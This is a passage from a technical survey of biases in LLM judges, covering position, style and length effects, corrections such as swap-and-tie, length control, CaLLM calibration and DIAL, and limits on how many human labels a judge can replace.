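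Style bias was much larger. When judges compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, the share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for prose by 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama, 0.68 for Claude, 0.72 for Flash and 0.76 for Gemini Pro. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, the judges' rates ranged from 53% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini Pro. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. But even if the human rate were 70%, Gemini Pro's would be far higher.

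The combined method had little effect on style bias, which rose slightly for Claude, from 0.68 to 0.73, stayed about the same for Gemini Pro, and fell from 0.40 to 0.35 for Llama. Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points even though its style bias did not fall. Reasoning first, when used alone, reduced style bias more, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini Pro.

The combined method moved most judges in the wrong direction on length. Soumik paired short answers with padded versions that added no new facts. Claude slightly preferred the short versions at baseline (−0.12) but slightly preferred the padded ones under the combined method (+0.14). GPT-4o, Llama and Flash also moved towards the padded versions, and only Gemini Pro moved away from them.

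When it reasoned before giving a verdict, Claude agreed with people far more often, but its measured biases stayed the same or got worse. Part of the reason is that it had called too many ties on pairs where people preferred one answer. At baseline it called 98 ties, close to the 97 people called, yet it had the lowest agreement of the five judges. With reasoning it called only 14, and 29 more of its verdicts matched the human label. The reasoning seems to have helped it find differences between answers it had treated as equal, which is more an improvement in judging than a removal of bias.

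The other four judges called too few ties. They called between 12 and 17 at baseline, so they were bound to miss at least 80 of the 97 pairs that people tied. The combined method raised their ties to between 62 and 83. The added ties probably account for much of Flash's gain, since swap-and-tie alone added 4.7 points and reasoning first alone added only 2.0. The main results don't include a test of the merged prompt in a single order, which would have separated the prompt's effect from the swap's.

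### Why swap-and-tie can lower accuracy

Soumik repeated the test on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where no label is a tie. Swap-and-tie now lowered every judge's score:

| Judge | Baseline | Swap-and-tie | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
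| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

Swap-and-tie changes a verdict only by turning it into a tie, which always counts as wrong when no human label is a tie. If a judge's verdict on a pair depends on the order of the answers, it has an even chance of being right when the judge sees only one order, but no chance after swap-and-tie. Agreement therefore fell even though the judges had not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

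The score falls from $c\,a + (1 - c)/2$ to $c\,a$, where $c$ is again the share of consistent pairs and $a$ is the accuracy on them.

Suppose a judge is consistent on 80% of pairs and right on 90% of those. It scores 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1) when it sees each pair in one order, chosen at random, but 72% with swap-and-tie, although its preferences are the same.

The loss is half the flip rate, so GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points suggests that it flipped on about 22% of the LLMBar pairs and was right on about 80% of the rest. Flash's drop of 1.5 points suggests that it flipped on only 3%. (These are rough estimates, because they assume the judges called few ties at baseline. The paper's text puts the drops at 4 to 13 points in one place and 3 to 13 in another, but its table gives 1.5 to 11.1.)

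The same reasoning explains why swap-and-tie helped on MT-Bench. Suppose people call a tie on a share t of the pairs that the judge flips. In one order, the judge is right on half of the others, or (1 − t)/2. With swap-and-tie, it is right on exactly the share t. The change for each flipped pair is

$$t - \frac{1 - t}{2} = \frac{3t - 1}{2}$$

This is positive only if t is more than one third. On LLMBar t is zero, so each flipped pair lowers the number of agreements by 0.5. People called only 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, so if the flips had been random, swap-and-tie would have lowered agreement there too. Agreement instead rose slightly for all five judges, which suggests that the judges flipped mostly on pairs that people also found close.

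Swap-and-tie detects close comparisons. It never makes a judge pick the better text more often, and it should never be the last step on data without ties. Swap-and-average uses the same two judge calls and still picks a winner on almost every pair. If the judge returns only written verdicts, counting each conflict as half right at least restores the score to 82% in the example.

Claude scored 87.0% on LLMBar with reasoning first, but 78.0% with the combined method, which includes reasoning. Testing only the combined method would have missed most of the improvement from reasoning first.

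### Length control

Length control grew out of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by an LLM judge's verdicts. It fits a statistical model to those verdicts with the difference in length as one of the inputs. In simplified form, the judge's log-odds in favour of X are

$$\ell = \theta + \gamma \times (\text{length of X} - \text{length of Y})$$

and the corrected verdict uses θ alone, as if the two texts were equally long. Suppose the judge's log-odds for X are 0.8, X is 100 words longer, and the model estimates that 100 extra words add 1.0. The corrected log-odds are −0.2, so Y wins.

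γ may also capture good qualities that tend to come with length, such as completeness, and subtracting it can then remove a preference that people share. Soumik's judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones in 88% to 100% of cases at baseline, so some of their preference for length was justified.

### Calibration on human labels

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a correction that, unlike those described so far, learns from human verdicts. The test used five datasets, with ties removed. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, a recent open 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, which output its confidence that people would prefer the first answer.

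A judge's confidence is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs where the judge gives it a 70% chance of being preferred, and likewise at other confidence levels. A judge can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups of pairs. Among the pairs given 70%, people might prefer the first answer 55% of the time when it is longer and 85% of the time when it is shorter. Multicalibration corrects the confidence in many such groups at once.

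CaLLM finds the groups itself. It represents each answer as a long list of numbers taken from inside the language model, subtracts one answer's list from the other's, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. It then trains decision trees on these numbers and the judge's confidence to predict where that confidence departs from the human labels. The researchers trained it on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, five times, keeping all comparisons with the same prompt on the same side of the split.

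The table gives accuracies in per cent. The PKU labels record which of two answers to a safety-related prompt people found more helpful, and the Arena and PPE labels are votes by chatbot users. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are standard calibration methods that use the same human labels and the judge's confidence, but not the answers.

| Method | PKU (73,900 pairs) | Arena (53,800) | PPE (10,200) | RewardBench (3,000) | MT-Bench (709) | Average change |
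| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 63 | 63 | 64 | 86 | 79 | |
| Swap-and-average | 64 | 65 | 65 | 88 | 80 | +1.4 |
| CalibraEval | 64 | 65 | 65 | 88 | 81 | +1.6 |
| PORTIA | 61 | 65 | 66 | 87 | 77 | +0.2 |
| Temperature or Platt scaling | 64 | 65 | 65 | 88 | 80 | +1.4 |
| CaLLM | 69 | 68 | 67 | 93 | 81 | +4.6 |

The standard errors are about one point, so the small differences between the position corrections mean little. CaLLM's advantage is clear on every dataset except MT-Bench, the smallest, where it ties with CalibraEval. Length control never beats CaLLM. With a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, CaLLM is again the most accurate on four datasets and ties for first on MT-Bench.

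In the table, temperature scaling has higher accuracies than the uncorrected judge and matches swap-and-average on all five datasets, but it shouldn't change any verdicts. It makes every probability more or less extreme by the same factor, which can't move any of them across 0.5. The calibration may have started from confidences already averaged over both orders, although the paper describes a single judgment per pair. If CaLLM started from the same averages, learning from the human labels added about 3.2 points, and swapping added the other 1.4.

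### Bias removed or preference learned

CaLLM and the simple calibration methods used the same labels, so CaLLM's gain over them must come from the information it uses about the answers. It could use that information to correct a bias in the judge. It could also learn what people prefer, as any model trained on human preferences would, including qualities that the judge's verdicts didn't reflect.

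The paper proves that the gain in accuracy is at least the average of $|2f^* - 1|$ over the verdicts that change, multiplied by their share of all verdicts, minus an allowance for remaining calibration errors. Here $f^*$ is the corrected confidence. If CaLLM changes 12% of verdicts and the corrected confidence in each new one is 65%, the gain is about 0.12 × 0.30, or 3.6 percentage points. The calculation is the same as for threshold correction, and it applies whether the judge was biased or lacked knowledge.

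The paper defines bias as any systematic gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices within a group. If people on some website love long answers and the judge is indifferent to length, the judge has a verbosity bias by this definition, and correcting it means making the judge favour long answers more. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't show whether length or any other attribute influences the judge.

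Some evidence suggests that length mattered. On PKU, the largest calibration error among groups defined by length was 22.5% for the uncorrected judge, 19.2% after swap-and-average and 5.6% with CaLLM. Two other multicalibration methods, which grouped pairs by general similarity, left this error at about 17% and had an accuracy of 64%, compared with CaLLM's 69%. CaLLM, which most reduced this error, was also the method that became more accurate, although it may have learned other things about the answers too.

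CaLLM gained most on RewardBench, seven points, but the labels there record verified correctness, so the gain could not have come from learning popular taste. CaLLM may have learned to recognise correct answers, or only the habits of whoever built the dataset, such as how deliberately wrong answers tend to look. When the researchers replaced the judge's internal numbers with those from a much smaller model, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93% to 91%. This is consistent with CaLLM using real information about the answers, though the smaller model's numbers also made it worse at correcting for length.

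Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One is to train the same decision trees without the judge's confidence. If they still came close to 69% on PKU, most of the gain would be learned preference, and the judge would contribute little. The other is to train CaLLM on one dataset and test it on another, because the judge's biases should carry over to new questions and voters, while the tastes of one group of voters may not.

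## What a gain from debiasing says about a judge

If a correction raises a judge's agreement with people, it must have reached some of the judge's errors, but the size of the gain doesn't reveal what those errors were. A judge and a human label can differ for at least five reasons, and each correction reaches only some of them:

| Source of disagreement | How a researcher can detect it | What can reduce it |
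| --- | --- | --- |
| Position effects | Swap the two texts | Threshold correction, swap-and-average |
| A preference for a feature such as length | Change the feature but keep the content | Length control, calibration on human labels |
| Random variation between runs | Repeat the same prompt | Averaging several answers |
| A real difference of taste | Compare separate groups of people | Calibration on labels from the people who matter |
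| Noise in the human labels | Ask the same people again | More labels, or more careful ones |

The last row has nothing to do with the judge, so no correction to the judge can help with it.

### Separating the sources

Random variation distorts measurements of the other sources. Wei and colleagues measure position bias as the judge's accuracy when the preferred text comes first minus its accuracy when that text comes second. If the judge reverses each verdict at random with probability q, both accuracies move towards 50%, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2q. Suppose the two accuracies are 80% and 60% and q is 0.1. Without the random reversals, they would be (0.80 − 0.10)/0.80 and (0.60 − 0.10)/0.80, or 87.5% and 62.5%. Taking a majority vote over many repeated answers would raise this judge's average accuracy from 70% to 75%, but it would also raise the measured position bias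 from 20 points to 25.

A judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still be unstable. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested judges with the randomness switched off and made superficial changes to the text, such as adding social-media fillers. Informal wording changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts, while single changes affected only about 2% of a GPT judge's. A researcher who adds bullet points and sees 12% of verdicts change might therefore be measuring general instability instead of style bias. Comparing the result with the effect of another trivial edit would help to tell the two apart.

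Differences of taste are harder to deal with because a correction can bring the judge closer to one group of people and further from another. *BayesJudge* shows this on SummEval. Its statistical model predicted each rater's hidden verdicts (win, loss or tie) from the other raters' verdicts, from GPT-4o-mini's, or from both. The table gives the share of correct predictions, in per cent:

| Evidence used | Predicting experts | Predicting crowd workers |
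| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 43.7 | 68.9 |
| The LLM judge | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| Both | 65.3 | 42.3 |

Adding the judge's verdicts improved predictions of experts' labels by more than 20 points and worsened predictions of crowd workers' labels by even more. Other raters' labels are poor predictors of experts' labels, partly because five of the eight raters are crowd workers. Pooling everyone's labels would hide this conflict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people.

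Forced-choice labels also don't show whether people have a preference. Suppose 60% of people pick X. Perhaps 60% prefer X and 40% prefer Y, or perhaps 20% prefer X and the other 80% see no difference and flip a coin. Both give a 60–40 split, and *BayesJudge* includes a proof that no number of forced choices can distinguish them. A judge that picks Y disagrees with most people in the first case but with only a fifth of them in the second. Allowing people to answer "tie" solves this problem.

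### Gains, null results and losses

A large gain from a correction that uses no human labels is good evidence that bias was obscuring usable preferences. When Liusie and colleagues moved a single cut-off, FlanT5-11B's accuracy on dialogue rose by almost 14 points, so the information behind that gain must already have been in the model's probabilities. The same inference doesn't work for CaLLM, which learns from human verdicts and could have learned the preferences from them.

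When debiasing brings no gain, the result is harder to interpret. The judge may have had little bias to remove. Position correction can add at most half the flip rate, so a judge that rarely flips can't gain much from it. Or the judge may have been severely biased but had no useful preference left once the bias was removed, like FlanT5-3B when it judged how well sentences expressed data.

A judge may also make errors that the correction doesn't address. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), five cheap judges found 61% of the best answers in a set where some answers were needlessly wordy. At least two of the judges had a strong position bias, but combining the verdicts from both orders by majority vote left the figure at 61%, because the vote didn't correct the judges' preference for wordiness. Position correction also had little room to help, since every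 answer had already appeared equally often in both positions.

When debiasing lowers a judge's agreement with people, the correction has usually removed real information about quality. Swap-and-tie is an exception, since in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* it lowered scores on LLMBar only by turning verdicts into ties.

Greater consistency alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a judge can become more consistent by repeating the same mistakes. Wei and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0.7 to 0. On summaries of online posts, its consistency between repeated runs rose from about 94% to 97%, but the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose only from 65.7% to 66.5%.

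### Why comparisons cannot separate length from quality

Researchers can measure position bias without human labels, but the same approach doesn't work for length. Xu and colleagues explain why with the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise comparison, in which the difference between two texts' scores determines how often one beats the other. They add one term for wordiness and one for position. When text a comes first and text b second, the log-odds that the judge picks a are

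$$\ell_{ab} = \theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

Here θ is a text's quality, x measures its wordiness (for example, 1 for a wordy text and 0 for a terse one), c is how strongly the judge rewards wordiness, and κ is the judge's preference for the first slot.

The data can determine position bias without an extra assumption, because swapping the texts reverses the sign of every term except κ.

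Swapping does nothing to separate length from quality, because a text takes both with it to its new position. The proof is short. Choose any number δ, raise the quality of every text by δ times its wordiness, and lower the bias coefficient by δ:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta$$

For any pair, the difference in quality then rises by $\delta(x_a - x_b)$ and the wordiness term falls by the same amount, so the log-odds don't change. Every predicted verdict therefore stays the same, and we can't use any set of comparisons to tell which value of c is right.

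For example, suppose a judge with no position bias prefers wordy text A to terse text B 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Quality of A | Quality of B | Reward for wordiness (c) | Log-odds for A | Better text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |

More data doesn't help. Xu and colleagues fitted the model to 48 sets of real verdicts with c fixed at different values, and the best fit was the same each time to four decimal places. The fits still matched when the number of comparisons rose 26-fold. They acknowledge that statisticians have long known about this kind of problem, but argue that researchers who debias LLM judges have overlooked it.

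Software that fits this model will still report a value for c, because it adds an assumption. The usual one is that quality and wordiness are unrelated. Let φ = θ + cx be a text's apparent quality, which the comparisons can determine. With weak priors (the assumptions about likely values that a Bayesian model starts from), the estimate is then roughly

$$\hat{c} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\varphi, x)}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

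The correction is based on how much apparent quality changes with wordiness. If wordy texts score 1.5 points higher on average, it subtracts about 1.5 points from each of them, even if they scored higher because they were better.

Length control for chatbots gives all of a chatbot's answers one shared quality score. Because those answers vary in length, the effect of length can be estimated separately from quality. But the estimate depends on the assumption that a chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

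*Opening LLM Judges (2026)* locates a judge's position and length biases inside the model and switches them off. This changes how the judge reaches its verdicts, but whether the new verdicts are better depends on how much of its preference for longer answers was justified.

### When correcting for length helps

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction where they knew the assumption was true. They built sets of 30 answers to a question about the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, and exactly five answers in each set were fully correct. They measured quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then made about half the answers wordier by adding authoritative-sounding clauses with no content, so that wordiness was almost unrelated to quality.

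Fifteen judges compared the answers in both orders. The measure was top-k recall, here the share of the five fully correct answers that appeared among the judge's top five, in per cent:

| Judge | Sets of answers | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50 | 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 60 | 87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 64 | 86 |
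| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 80 | 100 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 86 | 92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93 | 87 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 to 3 each | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 12 | 8 |

Five judges gained between 20 and 32 points after debiasing. They could tell true statements from false ones, but their preference for wordiness had been hiding this ability. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant individually, because the other three judges had too few sets for any result to reach significance. DeepSeek-Coder, which found almost none of the correct answers, had no useful preference for the correction to uncover.

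Judges with higher uncorrected recall gained less from debiasing, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between recall and gain across the 14 judges other than DeepSeek-Coder. Part of this is unavoidable, since a judge that starts at 100% can't improve. The seven perfect scores don't show that those judges were unbiased. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the seven, had an estimated wordiness coefficient of 0.46, so the factual errors may have been obvious enough to outweigh any preference for wordiness. A test with subtler differences in quality might expose such a preference.

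Claude Haiku 4.5's small loss suggests that correcting an almost unbiased judge makes it worse. In a simulation with a completely unbiased judge, the correction lowered recall from 86% to 79%. This is probably because wordiness and quality are never perfectly unrelated in a set of 30 texts, and the correction treats any chance relationship as bias.

The length-related bias was also more specific than a preference for long text. In pairs with the same content, GPT-4o-mini chose the version with authoritative-sounding clauses every time, but it penalised obvious filler. This may partly explain why tests of verbosity bias disagree. When Soumik padded answers without adding facts, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, while Llama and the two Gemini judges clearly preferred the longer versions.

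#### LLMBar

Xu and colleagues also tested length correction on the 419 pairs in LLMBar, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They fitted this version to the human labels, using the judge's preference averaged over both orders and the differences in length and formatting, and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. Agreement rose from 58% to 86% on the adversarial subset Neighbor and from 63% to 80% on another, Manual. On the ordinary pairs, where the longer answer was right about as often as the judge chose it, agreement fell from 94% to 93%.

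On Neighbor, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer in 40% of pairs, though the longer answer was right in only 13%, so its preference for length clearly caused many errors. But the corrected score of 86% is no evidence that the judge's preferences were otherwise good. Always picking the shorter answer would score about 87%, so the correction could have reached 86% by learning that shorter answers are usually right in this subset.

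#### SummEval and Nectar

On SummEval, the version that doesn't use human labels lowered top-k recall from 52% to 43% over 20 articles. People gave longer summaries higher ratings, but the correction treated this real relationship as bias and pushed good summaries down the ranking.

Top-two recall also fell from 58% to 52% on Nectar, a collection with seven answers to each prompt. Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, which itself favors detailed answers, so the drop shows that the corrected judge agrees less with GPT-4. It doesn't show whether people would disagree with the corrected ranking.

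In simulations, the benefit of correcting for length fell steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and eventually became a loss. This happened at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the number of texts and the strength of the judge's bias. The correction can help a strongly biased judge even when longer texts are often better, because it removes more bias than information about quality. There is no fixed correlation below which correcting for length is safe, and a researcher without trusted labels doesn't know the correlation.

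### Two ways to find out whether length matters

One remedy Xu and colleagues propose is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected ones. They tested this rule with five judges on 60 sets of texts, drawing the trusted labels 100 times for each set. With ten or more labels, the rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. A test on 60 sets can't prove that it never would, but it would probably do so in no more than about 6% of sets.

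However, the rule often failed to apply corrections that would have helped. Where wordiness was irrelevant to quality, it applied the correction only 34% of the time with 10 labels and 59% of the time with 40. With 40 labels, recall averaged 76%, compared with 61% without correction and 85% with the correction always applied.

The trusted labels can come from people or from a stronger LLM judge. Forty labels from a stronger judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons, but a researcher can reuse the decision on whether to apply the correction for similar texts. If the stronger judge also favors wordy texts, though, its labels may lead the researcher to reject a correction that people would have wanted, a risk that human labels avoid.

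The other remedy needs no trusted labels. The researcher shows the judge the same content in a terse version and a wordy one. The two versions have the same quality, so θ cancels, and only the bias towards wordiness and the position bias remain:

$$\text{log-odds for the wordy version} = \begin{cases} c + \kappa & \text{if it comes first} \\ c - \kappa & \text{if it comes second} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the judge picks the wordy version 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.62. Their average gives c = 1.0, and half their difference gives κ = 0.38.

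Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models, giving both versions of each text a single quality score. The data now favoured some values of c over others. They used log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit. Across a range of values of c, the best fit worsened by 10.8 units with eight texts and by 172.7 with 40. When they analysed the same verdicts without using the information about which versions belonged together, the fit was the same across the range for every number of texts.

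This method requires rewriting a text without changing its quality, which is easy with a list of facts about the Moon but much harder with a summary, where brevity may be part of the quality. The estimate also measures a preference for the kind of wordiness the researcher added, so it may not apply to texts that are longer because they contain more information.

### Calibrating 21 judges with a few human votes

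A judge with no position bias can still prefer different answers from the ones people prefer. Cai and colleagues treat position bias and differences from human preference as separate problems in DIAL, their method for ranking chatbots. They collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges, with the answers shown in both orders, on three sets of human preferences (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM).

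DIAL first estimates a position effect for each judge, along with the judge's score for every chatbot. It then finds the ranking that the judges broadly share and calibrates it with a small number of human votes.

The first step doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees chatbot A's answer before B's, B's before C's, and C's before A's. If b is its preference for the first slot and s is a chatbot's score, the three log-odds add up to

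$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b$$

The scores cancel, leaving only the position effect. When Cai and colleagues kept nearly all comparisons in one fixed order, methods that ignored order became much less accurate, while DIAL remained stable.

Using the judges' shared ranking leaves fewer values to estimate from human votes. Ranking 20 chatbots from human votes alone means estimating 19 independent score differences. If the judges' shared scores are right up to a scaling factor, the votes are needed only to estimate that factor. With n human votes, the expected excess prediction error is about 19/(2n) in the first case and 1/(2n) in the second, or 0.032 and 0.0017 for 300 votes. If the shared scores are wrong, however, they add an error that more votes don't remove.

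In this simplest version, human votes only rescale the differences between the chatbots' scores, so they can't change the chatbots' order except by reversing it completely. Cai and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive version, in which the votes can alter the shared ranking. It sets the weight given to the LLM judges by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a human vote left out of the fit.

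One simulation was designed so that people's preferences matched the judges' shared ranking. With up to 200 human votes, using that ranking raised Kendall's tau with the true ranking from 0.75 to 0.98. In another simulation, with 800 votes and less reliable data from the judges, tau was 0.89 with human votes alone, 0.78 to 0.90 with the fixed shared ranking, and 0.91 to 0.93 with the adaptive version.

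On Chatbot Arena, DIAL was most useful when there were few human votes. With fewer than 800, a ranking from human votes alone was sometimes impossible to calculate, because a chatbot that wins or loses all its comparisons in a small sample gets an infinite score. DIAL still produced rankings that agreed closely with votes it had not used.

Once there were enough votes to compare the methods, a simpler way of combining the same human votes with the judges' scores raised tau by only 0.017 to 0.056 over the votes alone. The adaptive version of DIAL stayed within 0.013 of this simpler method, which was measurably better only with 3,200 votes, the largest number tested.

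The shared ranking also failed for users who didn't write in English. Their prompts made up about one in nine of the Arena prompts, and on these a statistical test rejected the overall ranking in every usable split of the data. A shared ranking estimated only from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts passed the same test every time. The judges therefore seem to have had useful preferences about these answers, but pooling their verdicts with the much larger number on English prompts hid those preferences.

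### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels can also correct a judge's average verdict without anyone identifying its biases. Suppose an LLM judge picks a new chatbot as the winner in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. People label a separate random sample of 200, on which the judge picks the chatbot 64% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge's figure is six points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right win rate on average, whatever causes the judge's errors. It doesn't show which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong.

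How much human work this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes/no verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make n human labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is 2 × accuracy − 1. An unlimited number of machine verdicts then makes 100 human labels worth at most this many:

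| Judge's accuracy | ρ | Value of 100 human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.40 | 119 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 526 |

Even a judge with GPT-4's well-known 85% agreement would therefore save just under half of the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most double the value of the human labels. This holds when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge catches all ten errors but also marks ten correct answers as wrong. The judge's verdicts are correct 90% of the time, yet half of the answers it marks as wrong are right. With these verdicts, 100 human labels are worth at most 180.

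High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels. If a model answered 90% of questions correctly and the judge marked a random 90% of its answers as correct, the judge would have the right average and agree with the truth on about 82% of the answers. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were correct, so they would save no labels.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Llama got 79% of the questions right, but the resulting order of the top ten models was very different from the true one. A stronger model loses credit whenever it correctly answers a question that Llama got wrong. In the extreme case, where each question has two options and every ranked model is right whenever the judge is, the judge completely reverses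 the ranking.

Averaging over many verdicts doesn't solve this problem. An inaccurate judge can rank systems well if its errors affect them all equally, but here it makes most of its errors on the best models. With 85% agreement, the judge could in the worst case overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order.

In practice, the savings were often smaller than the twofold limit. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, the possible savings factor was below two for all six chatbots, though close to two for some. On MMLU, it was often well below two and exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the factor, but it stayed below two for models as good as the judge.

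A judge can save more human labels when judging is easier than doing the task. Checking whether a summary contains a particular fact, for example, may be much easier than writing the summary. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on savings from prediction-powered inference rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

DIAL can save more labels than this limit allows because it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. It assumes that people's preferences resemble a ranking the judges share. When they don't, as on the non-English prompts, its estimates can be biased. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need this assumption, but people must label a new sample for each chatbot, because a judge that overrates one by six points may underrate the next.
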